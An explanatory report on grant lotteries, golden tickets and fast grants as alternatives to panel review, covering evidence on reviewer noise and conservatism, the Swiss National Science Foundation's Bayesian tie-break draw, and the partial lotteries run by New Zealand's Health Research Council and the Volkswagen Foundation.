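# Grant lotteries, golden tickets and fast grants as alternatives to consensus panel review

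## Why look for alternatives to panel review?

Grant lotteries, golden tickets and fast grants are alternatives to panel review, the method most public funders use to choose which research to pay for. In panel review, a group of experts scores proposals, usually discusses them, and produces a shared ranking or recommendation. The method spread after the Second World War, as governments in the United States and Europe began to pay for science on a large scale. Tartari and Kolympiris report in *Peer review for science funding* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributed more than 80% of its $39 billion budget this way in 2021. Complaints about panel review are long-standing, and a number of funders have begun to act on them.

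### How a panel works

NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the NIH review procedure, which many studies of reviewers imitate. Each proposal goes to a review group of scientists, at least three of whom write critiques of its strengths and weaknesses and score it from 1 (best) to 9. The group then normally discusses only the better-scoring half of its proposals. Screening out proposals before full review is called triage. After the discussion, every member gives a score, including those who wrote no critique, and the average of these scores is the panel's result.

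If proposals are ranked by score, the funding line is the point where the money runs out. But at NIH, the final decision rests with the institute's leaders, who make the awards after staff draw up a funding plan using the panel's scores and critiques and the institute's priorities.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across science and engineering, gives its staff a larger role. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a programme officer picks outside experts to judge intellectual merit and benefit to society. The experts may review separately, as a panel, or both. The programme officer may also consider the balance of the whole portfolio, including a high-risk project's potential to transform its field. The officer then makes a recommendation, which a division director normally approves. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*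 (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF has for now dropped a plan to change this process to fit a White House budget office proposal.

People often confuse two complaints about panels. One is that their rankings are noisy, so a different set of reviewers would have produced a different ranking. The other is that reviewers are conservative, and most sets of them would mark down the same risky proposal. These problems call for different remedies. Adding reviewers reduces noise, because random errors cancel out in an average, but it doesn't reduce a dislike of risk that they all share. A bigger panel may only apply that dislike more consistently.

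### Noise

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 real proposals for the standard NIH research grant. NIH had funded half of these at the first attempt and rejected the other half, though it later funded revised versions. Each scientist reviewed three proposals, so about 26 people scored each one, far more than in any real competition. With that many scores, the researchers could estimate reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals rather than from who reviewed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the overall score was 0.2 with three reviewers, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve.

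If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). By this formula, the estimates of Forscher and colleagues correspond to an r of about 0.08, so one expert's reading provides very little signal.

Some of that is due to the study's design. All 48 proposals were good enough to win money eventually, and reviewers find it harder to separate proposals of similar quality. The reviewers also did not meet to discuss them. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, gives better figures, based on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that a proposal typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, the funders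 would need 8 to 14 reviewers for every proposal.

In simulated NIH panels, discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel but not between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. In a paper from the same line of research, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) concluded that the result depended more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

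Differences in how harshly reviewers mark seem to explain little of their disagreement. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for the reviewer's severity would have cut disagreement by about 1.5%. These results give little support to the explanation a member of Pier's team offers in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), that reviewers are consistent with themselves but differ in how they turn a number of weaknesses into a score. Reviewers whom funders had chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed more than general panel members did. So training reviewers or recruiting better-informed ones looks unlikely to remove much of the disagreement.

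Reviewers disagree most near the funding line. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, set a hypothetical cut-off and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of it an application fell 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because the fundable scores covered a much narrower range than the unfundable ones.

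Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed data from NIH and another US review body. Reliability was above 0.6 across the full range of proposals, and estimates near zero appeared mainly when they looked at the top proposals alone. They warn against treating those low estimates as proof that review is arbitrary. That is fair for the process as a whole, but it is less reassuring for applicants, because a funder that can pay for one proposal in five must choose among good proposals, where the scores carry the least information.

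By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found high agreement among reviewers in a large European Union fellowship and training scheme. But it measured how close the reviewers' scores were to one another, and scores can be close because every proposal gets much the same mark. For that reason, one of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability.

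In a 2026 notice, NIH acknowledged that review scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability" and proposed reporting only whether a proposal fell in the top quarter, the next quarter, or the bottom half.

### Conservatism

Noise would hurt safe and risky proposals alike. To test whether reviewers treat risky proposals differently, Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, ran an experiment with 605 scientists who had recently served as reviewers. Each took the role of a panel member who had not read the proposal and had to score it from a colleague's summary of 300 to 400 words. Everyone scored a summary with no weaknesses, plus one of three others assigned at random. In these, the scientific approach, the lead scientist, or both carried a moderate risk. The approach was risky because the later stages could not go ahead if the first stage turned up serious side effects.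 All three risky versions described the project's importance and novelty in the same way.

Risk predicted the overall score more strongly than the strengths did. In the model, which also accounted for reviewers' scores on the separate criteria, a risky approach multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by about 22, a risky lead scientist by 15, and the two together by 36. These estimates are very uncertain (the one for a risky approach ranges from 5.5 to 85), so their direction is more reliable than their size.

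When a proposal carried a risk, reviewers' ratings of its importance and novelty had less bearing on its overall score. A personality questionnaire used as a proxy for reviewers' appetite for risk did not predict the overall scores they gave, so choosing bolder reviewers may not help.

This was a mock exercise without full proposals or discussion, and fewer than 8% of the scientists invited completed it. Any sensible reviewer would also score a proposal with a real weakness below one with none. The evidence for the complaint is that the weakness crowded out the merits. The 2024 simulation *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* similarly found that weaknesses were more influential than strengths.

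Real funding decisions also show a penalty for risky work. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) compared the riskiest tenth of 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 with the safest. The study measured risk in four ways from the papers each grant produced, including whether the results were hits or flops and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. Renewal rates for the riskiest tenth were 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points lower, depending on the measure. Novel work was renewed more often than average, which is a reason to treat risk and novelty separately. The data cannot establish cause. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny of risky work is justified, but they suspect that NIH's reviewers apply too much.

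Caution about novel proposals can enter at different stages of review. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe a ten-year study of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder. Reviewers working alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score, against an overall success rate of 21.4%. The panel discussions seem to have caused this gap. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, however, individual evaluators marked down the most novel proposals before anyone met.

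Scoring forms may add to the problem. A reviewer who sees a small chance of a spectacular result but can give only one score will tend to give a low one. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that the proposal then looks the same as one with a good chance of a dull result.

### When 5, 5, 1 loses to 4, 4, 4

Riskier proposals in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment also drew more scattered scores, and averaging can work against a split proposal, one that some reviewers rate very highly and others rate poorly. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is best (at NIH, lower scores are better), a split proposal might get 5, 5 and 1, for an average of 3.67. Another proposal might get 4, 4 and 4, for an average of 4. A funder that follows the average and can fund only one of them will pick the second, which no reviewer thought outstanding.

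Whether that is a mistake depends on facts that the scores leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe proposal has an 80% chance of a result worth 10, for an expected value of 8. The split proposal has a 10% chance of a result worth 200 if the two enthusiasts are right, for an expected value of 20, and is worth nothing if the dissenter is right. The split proposal is then the better bet if the enthusiasts have more than a 40% chance of being right (8 divided by 20). If the result were worth 90 instead of 200, they would need a chance of more than about 89%. So the average score misleads when payoffs are very uneven and the enthusiasts know something that the dissenter doesn't.

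If the dissenter has seen that the method cannot work, for a reason the other two reviewers lacked the expertise to spot, then the 1 is the only informed score of the three and the average of 3.67 is far too generous. Discussion helps in this case, because the dissenter can explain the flaw and the other two can check it. But Hesselberg and colleagues note that people also converge on a score because they defer to authority or to the first number they heard.

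Scientists see some value in disagreement among reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists care about disagreement as well as the average score, and that those with the most expertise on a proposal like disagreement most. Following these experts' preferences would change marginal funding decisions for about 10% of projects. This is evidence of what scientists would choose, not of whether split scores predict better research.

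### What panels do well

Panels are good at screening out unsound work. Reviewers agree far more about which proposals are poor than about which are best, and Tartari and Kolympiris cite several studies in which review picked out stronger research, measured by later publications and citations. Any replacement has to screen out unsound work too, or keep a panel to do it.

Applicants also get feedback. NSF sends them every review used in the decision, with the reviewers' identities removed, and any panel summary. But feedback takes time, and reviewers have little of it. With more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cuts the share that panels discuss from about half to 30–35% and drops the narrative account of the discussion.

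Panels also spread responsibility. A single reviewer can't easily reward a friend or block a rival, and an official who turns down a proposal can point to the judgement of several experts. Public agencies need that protection because they answer to politicians. The same need may lead them to favour projects that are unlikely to embarrass anyone.

### Four alternatives

A partial lottery is a random draw among proposals that reviewers have judged fundable. It mainly addresses noise, because it stops funders from acting on tiny, meaningless differences in score. It can also help against conservatism, but only if risky proposals reach the draw.

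A golden ticket is a reviewer's right to secure or prioritize funding for one proposal, whatever the other reviewers think. It is meant to counter conservatism. Either reviewer who gave a 5 could use one to save the proposal scored 5, 5, 1. It does not reduce noise, because the outcome then depends more on who the reviewers are.

In a fast grant scheme, a small group decides on short applications within days or a few weeks. Fast grants mainly address another complaint about panel review, that it involves too much delay and paperwork, but a small group that doesn't need consensus may also be more willing to take risks.

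A focused research organization is a temporary non-profit with full-time staff and milestones, set up to solve one defined technical problem. It addresses the conservatism of panel review only indirectly, by supporting work that does not fit an ordinary project grant to a university laboratory, and it does not address the noise in panel decisions.

*NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), written by the agency's acting head, announced experiments with golden tickets for ideas that may be "too divisive for committee consensus", more short grants with rapid decisions, and support for time-bound organizations that pursue a single technical goal.

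## How does the Swiss National Science Foundation choose which proposals to draw by lot?

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, runs a tie-break lottery, a partial lottery limited to proposals near the funding line that reviewers cannot tell apart. Most funders that draw lots do so among all proposals that meet a minimum standard. The SNSF instead uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each proposal is to be better than its rivals, and draws lots only among those the model cannot separate with much confidence.

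### From one fellowship to every scheme

The SNSF first tried drawing lots between 2018 and 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that sends researchers abroad for two years soon after their doctorate. Its board reviewed the trial and extended the draw to all schemes for use as a last resort, according to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate*. The extension came in March 2021. Matthias Egger, then the SNSF's president, gave bias as the reason, saying that it "often creeps in and influences the final call" when applications are of similar quality (MHIR Community Blog, *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions*, 2021).

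In 2022 the SNSF adopted one evaluation procedure for almost all its schemes and began using the statistical ranking regularly. SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* describes the current steps. After discussing a proposal, each panel member scores it from 1 to 9, and nobody sees the other scores until everyone has voted. The model then ranks the proposals, and a committee sets the funding line according to the budget. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee may draw lots among them or fund none.

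Few proposals end up in a draw. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), an outside review commissioned by the SNSF, covered 55 panels from the new procedure's first two years. About 6% of all submitted proposals entered a draw, or 8% of the 3,137 that panels discussed. Of these roughly 260 proposals, 60% were funded, and they made up about one in eleven of all funded proposals.

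Thirteen panels sent no proposals to a draw, while one fellowship panel in the social sciences and humanities sent 29% of those it discussed. This variation may be why some panel members told the evaluators that a quarter or a third of proposals were going to a draw, when they thought 5–10% would be about right.

CultureBase's figures are the most recent detailed ones, but the approval rate in Project Funding, the SNSF's largest scheme, has since fallen from 36% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the SNSF's *Annual report 2025* (2026). The funding line is now higher in the ranking, and the number of proposals clustered around it may have changed.

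### From scores to a draw

The method comes from Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, a paper by the SNSF's data team and academic statisticians. It starts from the panel members' individual scores. If member j gives proposal i the score y_ij, the model treats that score as a sum of four parts:

y_ij = m + θ_i + λ_ij + ε_ij

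Here m is the average of all the scores, and θ_i (theta) is the proposal's quality, measured as its distance above or below that average. The third term, λ_ij (lambda), represents the member's marking habits. Its average for each member is negative if they mark more harshly than their colleagues and positive if they mark more generously. The last term, ε_ij (epsilon), is noise.

This is a Bayesian hierarchical model. "Bayesian" means that it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows that range using the scores. "Hierarchical" means that it treats the proposals as one population whose qualities follow a bell curve, and treats the panel members in the same way. An extreme estimate based on only a few scores therefore moves towards the average. For each proposal, the model produces a range of possible qualities with a probability for each.

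From these spreads, the model calculates the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. Adding up those probabilities gives a proposal's expected rank (ER), where 1 is the best:

ER_i = 1 + Σ Pr(θ_i ≤ θ_k), summed over every rival k

A proposal certain to beat all its rivals has an expected rank of 1. A proposal with only one rival, and a 30% chance of ranking below it, has an expected rank of 1.3.

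The budget then sets a provisional funding line. If it covers 20 grants, the line is the expected rank of the proposal in 20th place.

Finally, each proposal gets a 50% credible interval, a range of ranks that leaves out at most a quarter of the probability at either end. The SNSF funds a proposal outright if its whole interval is better than the funding line and rejects it if the whole interval is worse. Proposals whose intervals contain the line enter the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

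### Six proposals and three grants

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six proposals compete for three grants. For proposal C, the model puts the probability that each rival is better at 0.98 for A, 0.96 for B, 0.46 for D, 0.42 for E and 0.01 for F. Its expected rank is 1 + 0.98 + 0.96 + 0.46 + 0.42 + 0.01 = 3.83. The same sum for the others gives this table:

| Proposal | Expected rank | 50% credible interval | Outcome |
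|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.48 | 1 to 2 | Funded outright |
| B | 1.67 | 1 to 2 | Funded outright |
| C | 3.83 | 3 to 5 | Enters the draw |
| D | 3.97 | 3 to 5 | Enters the draw |
| E | 4.10 | 3 to 5 | Enters the draw |
| F | 5.96 | 6 to 6 | Rejected |

C is in third place, so the funding line is 3.83. The intervals for A and B are entirely on the better side of that line, so they receive two of the grants. The intervals for C, D and E contain 3.83, so these three draw lots for the last grant, each with a one-in-three chance. Under an ordinary ranking, C would have received it, although the estimated chance that C is better than D is only 54% under the model.

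With money for four grants, the line would move to D's expected rank of 3.97, and C, D and E would draw for two grants. With money for only two, the line would be at 1.67, which falls only within A's and B's intervals. The SNSF could pay for both, so there would be no draw.

### What the method did with real scores

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to two calls from 2020. The first was a Postdoc.Mobility call with 181 applications. Triage settled the strongest and weakest cases, leaving panels to discuss 79 applications and award the remaining 32 fellowships. In three of the five panels (humanities, social sciences and biology), the method showed a clear gap at the funding line, so no draw was needed. In medicine, five proposals would have been funded outright and two more drawn from the next four. In science and engineering, four would have been funded outright and two more also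 drawn from the next four.

The second call was for Project Funding in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, with 353 proposals and money for about 106. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) reran the SNSF's rule on these scores. The rule funded 28.0% of the proposals (99) outright and sent 3.7% (13) to a draw for the remaining seven grants, giving each a 54% chance of success.

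Score reliability was much higher in this call (0.82 to 0.85) than in the fellowship panels (0.31 to 0.50). Heyard and colleagues attributed part of the gap to triage, which had left only middling proposals in the fellowship data.

The model changes the ranking very little. In a simulation by Heyard and colleagues with 50 proposals and ten panel members, the version they recommend had a mean squared error of 3.7, compared with 4.3 for a ranking by plain averages, which is a typical error of about 1.9 places instead of 2.1. Correcting for harsh reviewers matters most when different people score different proposals. In the SNSF's 2020 data, more than 91% of the possible pairs of reviewer and proposal had a score, so a harsh reviewer lowered the scores of nearly all the proposals.

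CultureBase found much the same when it compared the SNSF's real decisions with a hypothetical ranking by averages. Of the proposals that the SNSF funded outright, 99.8% would also have won on averages. The differences were near the funding line, where about 3.3% of discussed proposals entered a draw but would have won on averages, and another 3.7% entered a draw but would have lost on averages. If this last group won at the overall rate of 60%, about 2% of discussed proposals got grants through the draw but would have been turned down in a ranking by averages.

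### How wide should the interval be?

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice". The statistics don't require it, but lotteries are controversial, and a narrow interval keeps the lottery groups small. As a result, the SNSF treats some fairly uncertain cases as settled. A proposal whose interval stops just short of the funding line may have almost a one-in-four chance of belonging on the other side. With a 95% interval, that chance would be at most one in forty, but many more proposals would enter the draw.

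The same interval also produces draws of very different sizes, because the number of ranks it covers depends on how close the proposals' scores are. In the fellowship panel that sent 29% of its proposals to a draw, 57% of the average scores were within half a point of the funding line, and a typical interval covered 14% of the ranking. In one Project Funding panel, only 12% of the scores were that close, a typical interval covered 4% of the ranking, and 1% of proposals entered the draw. The draw should be larger when scores are close, since a panel that gives almost every proposal the same mark has provided little basis for choosing. But a funder that promised to keep draws below a fixed limit, such as 10% of proposals, would have to narrow the interval in the panels whose scores do least to distinguish the proposals.

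Small changes to the model can also determine which proposals enter the draw. In the first version of their paper, Heyard and colleagues recommended that the social sciences fellowship panel fund six proposals and draw lots between the seventh and eighth, giving each an even chance. In the final version, with the same scores and a slightly revised model, they recommended funding the seventh outright and rejecting the eighth. The SNSF's committee can still use its judgement to decide whether to hold a draw at all.

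### Should overlapping proposals get equal chances?

In the example above, C, D and E have equal chances even though the model ranks C slightly higher. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder that fully trusts such a model gains nothing by drawing lots. The model gives each proposal an expected value based on its scores. The expected value of a draw is a weighted average of those values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Giving the last grant to C is therefore at least as good as any lottery.

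This weakens the SNSF's case for the draw. Heyard and colleagues argue that drawing lots avoids long panel discussions of borderline proposals, which can let bias in. But the SNSF could also avoid those discussions by funding proposals in order of expected rank. A better defence is that the model is too crude for anyone to trust a 54% probability. It assumes bell curves, treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, and cannot detect a prejudice that panel members share. A funder also loses almost nothing if the draw picks D over C when the two are nearly level.

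Goldberg and colleagues build their alternative rule, MERIT, on this distrust. It starts from an interval for the quality of each proposal, which a funder can obtain in several ways, for instance from the lowest and highest scores that reviewers gave. If two intervals overlap, MERIT allows that either proposal might be the better one, and attaches no probability to either order. If one interval lies wholly above another, it treats the order as settled. The rule then looks at every ranking that fits these facts and chooses the chances that do best in the worst case:

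maximize, over the chances p, the minimum over possible rankings of Σ p_i × [1 if proposal i is truly in the top k, otherwise 0]

where k is the number of grants and the chances add up to k. In words, MERIT maximizes the number of truly top-k proposals that the funder can expect to pick, even if the true ranking is the least convenient one.

The six proposals show why a cautious funder might want a draw. A and B are certainly in the top three, but the third place could belong to C, D or E. If the funder picks C, at worst it funds only two of the true top three. If it draws one of C, D and E with equal chances, it funds 2⅓ of the true top three on average, whichever of them is really third.

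Here MERIT and the SNSF's rule give the same answer. They can differ when the overlaps are uneven, because the SNSF gives every proposal in the draw the same chance, while MERIT can favour a proposal that clearly beats more of its rivals. With one set of intervals for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, MERIT gave papers chances ranging from 0.16 to 0.83, whereas the SNSF's rule gave every paper in the draw a chance of 0.20. On the SNSF's own 353 proposals, though, the two rules gave almost identical results, so switching to MERIT would change few of the SNSF's decisions. MERIT funded 28.3% of those proposals outright and put 3.4% in a draw at even odds. In simulations that used the SNSF's type of model, MERIT, the SNSF's rule and a ranking with no draw picked about equally good proposals on average.

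Under the SNSF's rule, a bigger budget can hurt an applicant. Suppose two proposals overlap at the top and there is money for one grant, so each has a one-half chance. With money for a second grant, the first proposal is certain to win, but the funding line moves down to where the other overlaps with two weaker rivals, and its chance falls to one third. Goldberg and colleagues found this effect in the SNSF's 2020 data, where raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524. MERIT has the same flaw, and they prove that no rule that always does best in the worst case can avoid it.

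In an extreme case, a tiny change in one proposal's estimate can switch the SNSF's rule from funding the top three outright to drawing among all ten candidates. MERIT, another lottery design, rules out a swing that large but still allows smaller jumps. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) reports that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs. The tests covered MERIT and the SNSF's rule, using the SNSF's data and reviews from two conferences. The lottery is meant to stop small differences in score from deciding who gets money. It reduces their effect at the funding line, but they can still sharply change a proposal's chances at the two cutoffs it creates, one between outright funding and the draw and the other between the draw and rejection.

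Their solution, the Clipped Linear Lottery, removes the sudden jumps, so that a small change in a score makes only a small change in any proposal's chance of funding. A proposal's chance is w × u + b, where u is its average score on a scale from 0 to 1, w is the steepness that the funder chooses, and b is a constant that makes the chances add up to the number of grants. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. In one of their examples, four proposals compete for two grants, with w = 2 and b = −0.6. A proposal with a score of 0.4 gets a chance of 0.2, and one with 0.7 gets 0.8. The weakest proposal has no chance, and the strongest is certain to be funded.

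The slope relies on equal gaps in score being worth the same, so that the gap between 0.4 and 0.5 is worth as much as the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. MERIT does not need that assumption because it uses only the order of the intervals. The slope is easier to explain, which matters at the SNSF because only 62% of the panel members in CultureBase's survey said they understood the Bayesian ranking very or reasonably well, compared with 96% for the ordinary assessment by referees.

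### The panel's view of risk

All these rules address noise but don't change how the panel views risk. The SNSF's model corrects for strictness by comparing panel members with one another, so it can detect one member who marks low, but not a whole panel that marks low for the same reason. If every member takes two points off a proposal because its method might fail, the model estimates that the proposal is of lower quality. Its expected rank drops, and it may rank too low to enter the draw. Panels can also reject weak-looking proposals at triage, before the model ranks anything.

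The model also gives no special treatment to a split proposal, one on which reviewers disagree. The version that Heyard and colleagues recommend assumes that every proposal's scores are equally noisy. If the same three people score one proposal 5, 5 and 1 and give another 3.67 each, the model estimates the same quality for both, with the same uncertainty. Heyard and colleagues also tested versions that allow more noise for some proposals than for others. The wider intervals might bring a few more split proposals into the draw, but they could also pull in some that would otherwise have been funded without one.

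The SNSF had a separate scheme, Spark, for novel and unconventional ideas. The SNSF has suspended Spark from 2026 until at least the end of 2027 as part of its response to federal budget cuts.

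## What did the exploratory lotteries in New Zealand and at the Volkswagen Foundation fund?

The Health Research Council of New Zealand (HRC), the country's main public funder of health research, and the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, used partial lotteries to look for unconventional projects that an ordinary panel might turn down. The SNSF, by contrast, draws lots only to settle close calls. The HRC and the Volkswagen Foundation both invited ideas with little evidence behind them, hid applicants' names from the reviewers, and drew lots among all the proposals that reviewers considered fundable. The Volkswagen Foundation also guaranteed grants to its jury's favourites, which allowed it to compare the jury's choices with projects picked by lot.

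### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

An Explorer Grant pays up to NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000 in 2020) over at most two years. The HRC began drawing lots for these grants in 2013, though some accounts say 2015. Liu, Choy and colleagues, some of whom worked at the HRC, report in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020) that 17 proposals reached the draw in a 2013 round and three won.

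In the procedure they describe, applicants submitted six-page proposals without identifying themselves. Three panel members read each proposal and voted yes or no on two criteria. A proposal had to be potentially transformative, meaning it could radically change what is known or open a new line of research, rather than just take the next step in existing work. It also had to be viable, with a method that might work and a realistic prospect of progress within the grant's term. Nobody scored or ranked the proposals, and the HRC sought no outside reviews. New Zealand is small enough for reviewers to guess who wrote a proposal, so panel members who thought they recognised an applicant had to step aside.

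Proposals with at least two yes votes entered the draw. The HRC gave each one a random number in a spreadsheet and funded them in ascending order until the money ran out.

Liu and colleagues' figures for the first seven rounds show how much of the selection happened before the draw:

| Round | Applications | Passed the panel | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
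| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 |

Panels turned down 308 proposals, and the draw eliminated only 30. In 2016 and 2018 the HRC had enough money to fund every proposal that passed, so it didn't need a draw. From 2014 onwards only a quarter of proposals passed, but 77% of those received a grant.

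More recent application figures are less complete: the Health Research Council's *Annual Report 2025* gives a combined total of 629 applications for six types of grant, with no separate count for Explorer Grants. The council's *NZ researchers awarded $71.4M to tackle pressing health issues* lists 15 Explorer Grants from the 2025 round, worth NZ$2.25 million. The 2026 round also produced at least 15. The University of Otago won eight, and the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) reports seven for its own researchers.

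The scheme has remained small. Liu and colleagues put it at 2% of the HRC's annual funding, and the 15 grants from 2025 come to about the same share of the NZ$107.6 million the HRC committed to new contracts in the year to June 2025.

### How the rules have changed

Under the original rules, a proposal could enter the draw with the support of two of its three reviewers. The Health Research Council (HRC) later made this harder. Proposals passed automatically only if all three reviewers supported them, and the committee either rejected the others or discussed them at a meeting, where a majority could still let them through. For 2026 the HRC dropped the meeting and returned to a simple majority, according to its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025). Without the meeting, a persuasive sceptic has less opportunity to change the others' minds, and applicants no longer get feedback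 from the committee.

A proposal must now meet a third criterion, that it is likely to advance the health of Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people. For the 2026 round, the HRC also gave priority to research that would improve healthcare delivery, lead to commercial products, support clinicians who do research, or help meet government health targets. It excluded basic research on biological mechanisms unless applicants could show a path to better health. These conditions could deter some of the unconventional work the scheme is meant to attract, because an applicant with a new theory may not yet know how it could be used.

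After the draw, the HRC's governing council gives formal final approval, and the guidelines allow it to consider government priorities and the balance of the whole portfolio.

### What the Explorer Grants paid for

One of Otago's 2026 projects concerns antimicrobial peptides, short molecules that many organisms use to fight infection. Researchers usually look for new ones in genomes. The project will compare natural peptides with synthetic ones that have the same chemical features, to find out whether biological origin matters. This fits the HRC's criteria well, because finding that origin doesn't matter would undermine an assumption behind much of the search for new drugs of this kind.

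Other projects are unusual mainly in their subject. One studies how interest rates and local taxes affect health, and another examines young people's and clinicians' views on writing mental health notes together. The University of Auckland (2025) lists an "acoustic wellness monitor" and a project on therapeutic dance that uses generative AI among the 2025 awards.

A few of the projects look more like next steps in existing work. One Otago team is developing a mouth spray from green-lipped mussel oil for the painful ulcers that cancer treatment can cause, and has already found in the laboratory that the oil reduces signs of inflammation. Another will test whether subtypes of obesity that it identified in earlier brain recordings predict how patients respond to weight-loss drugs. By contrast, the HRC's guidelines describe transformative research as "likely to be untested and lacking supporting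 data". The public summaries are short and may leave out what struck the reviewers as new, but they suggest that a draw for unconventional research can fund fairly conventional proposals if the panel lets them into the draw.

There is little evidence on what the grants achieved. The HRC counted 17 transformative Explorer contracts in 2023/24 and 19 in 2024/25, but this doesn't measure results, because a proposal must look transformative to be funded. The HRC also reports that Explorer Grants produce more innovative outputs per NZ$1 million than its larger grants do. Its annual report gives no figures for this comparison, which also favours small grants. Ten teams with NZ$150,000 each will probably report more separate outputs than one team with NZ$1.5 million, even if the single team's work matters more. Judging the lottery itself would require knowing what a panel would have picked from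 the same proposals. The HRC's data can be used to estimate the effect of the funding, because only chance separates the winners from the proposals that passed but lost the draw.

### An uncertain future

The Health Research Council (HRC) expects to award 10 to 12 Explorer Grants in the 2027 round, according to its *Research Investment Plan 2026/27* (2026). It has exempted that round from its research priorities, so applicants can propose ideas from any field of health research. But the scheme is shrinking. The HRC's target for transformative Explorer contracts was 15 to 25 in 2024/25 and is now "more than 8". The HRC's *Statement of Performance Expectations 2026/27* (2026) attributes the cut to a smaller budget and a decision to concentrate on larger, longer grants with more direct benefits for health and the economy.

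The exemption may not last, because in October 2026 the government published new five-year plans for science and said all public research funding should follow them. According to the Health Research Council's *Government releases Pillar Investment Plans to guide science investment* (2026), the HRC is still working out what this means for its current and future rounds.

The government also plans to close the HRC and give its funding decisions to a new independent board. The HRC expects the change to be complete in 2028. *Research Funding New Zealand*, a page from the country's business ministry (MBIE), describes the new board's role but doesn't mention Explorer Grants or lotteries.

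### The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!"

The Volkswagen Foundation opened the first call for "Experiment!" in 2013. It offered up to €120,000 over a maximum of 18 months to researchers in Germany with a doctorate who worked in the natural sciences, engineering or life sciences. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023), an evaluation that the foundation paid for, reports that applicants wrote at most three anonymous pages about an entirely new idea, without citing their own preliminary work, and added a one-page assessment of the project. The foundation accepted in advance that some projects would fail.

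In the first four rounds, a jury chose all the winners. The foundation added a draw in 2017. Knoke describes the steps in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article for the foundation. Staff first checked applications against the programme's criteria and kept 80 to 120 of them. Each round from 2017 attracted 594 to 824 applications, so this check removed roughly 80 to 90% before any outside scientist had read them.

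Two jury members with relevant expertise then assessed each remaining proposal. The full jury, eight to ten scientists recruited from several countries as generalists, met to choose the best 15 to 20, which were guaranteed grants. It also decided which others were good enough for the draw. The foundation then put all the fundable proposals, including the jury's choices, into a lottery drum and drew as many proposals as the jury had chosen, while its legal adviser watched.

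The drum could therefore pick a proposal that already had a grant. Neither Knoke nor Röbbecke and Simon explain what happened then. The foundation made 29 grants in 2017, 37 in 2018 and 33 in 2019. If the jury and the draw had each supplied the same number of different projects, these totals would be even. The odd totals suggest that a proposal chosen both ways counted once and the foundation did not draw a replacement, but a winner turning down a grant would have the same effect.

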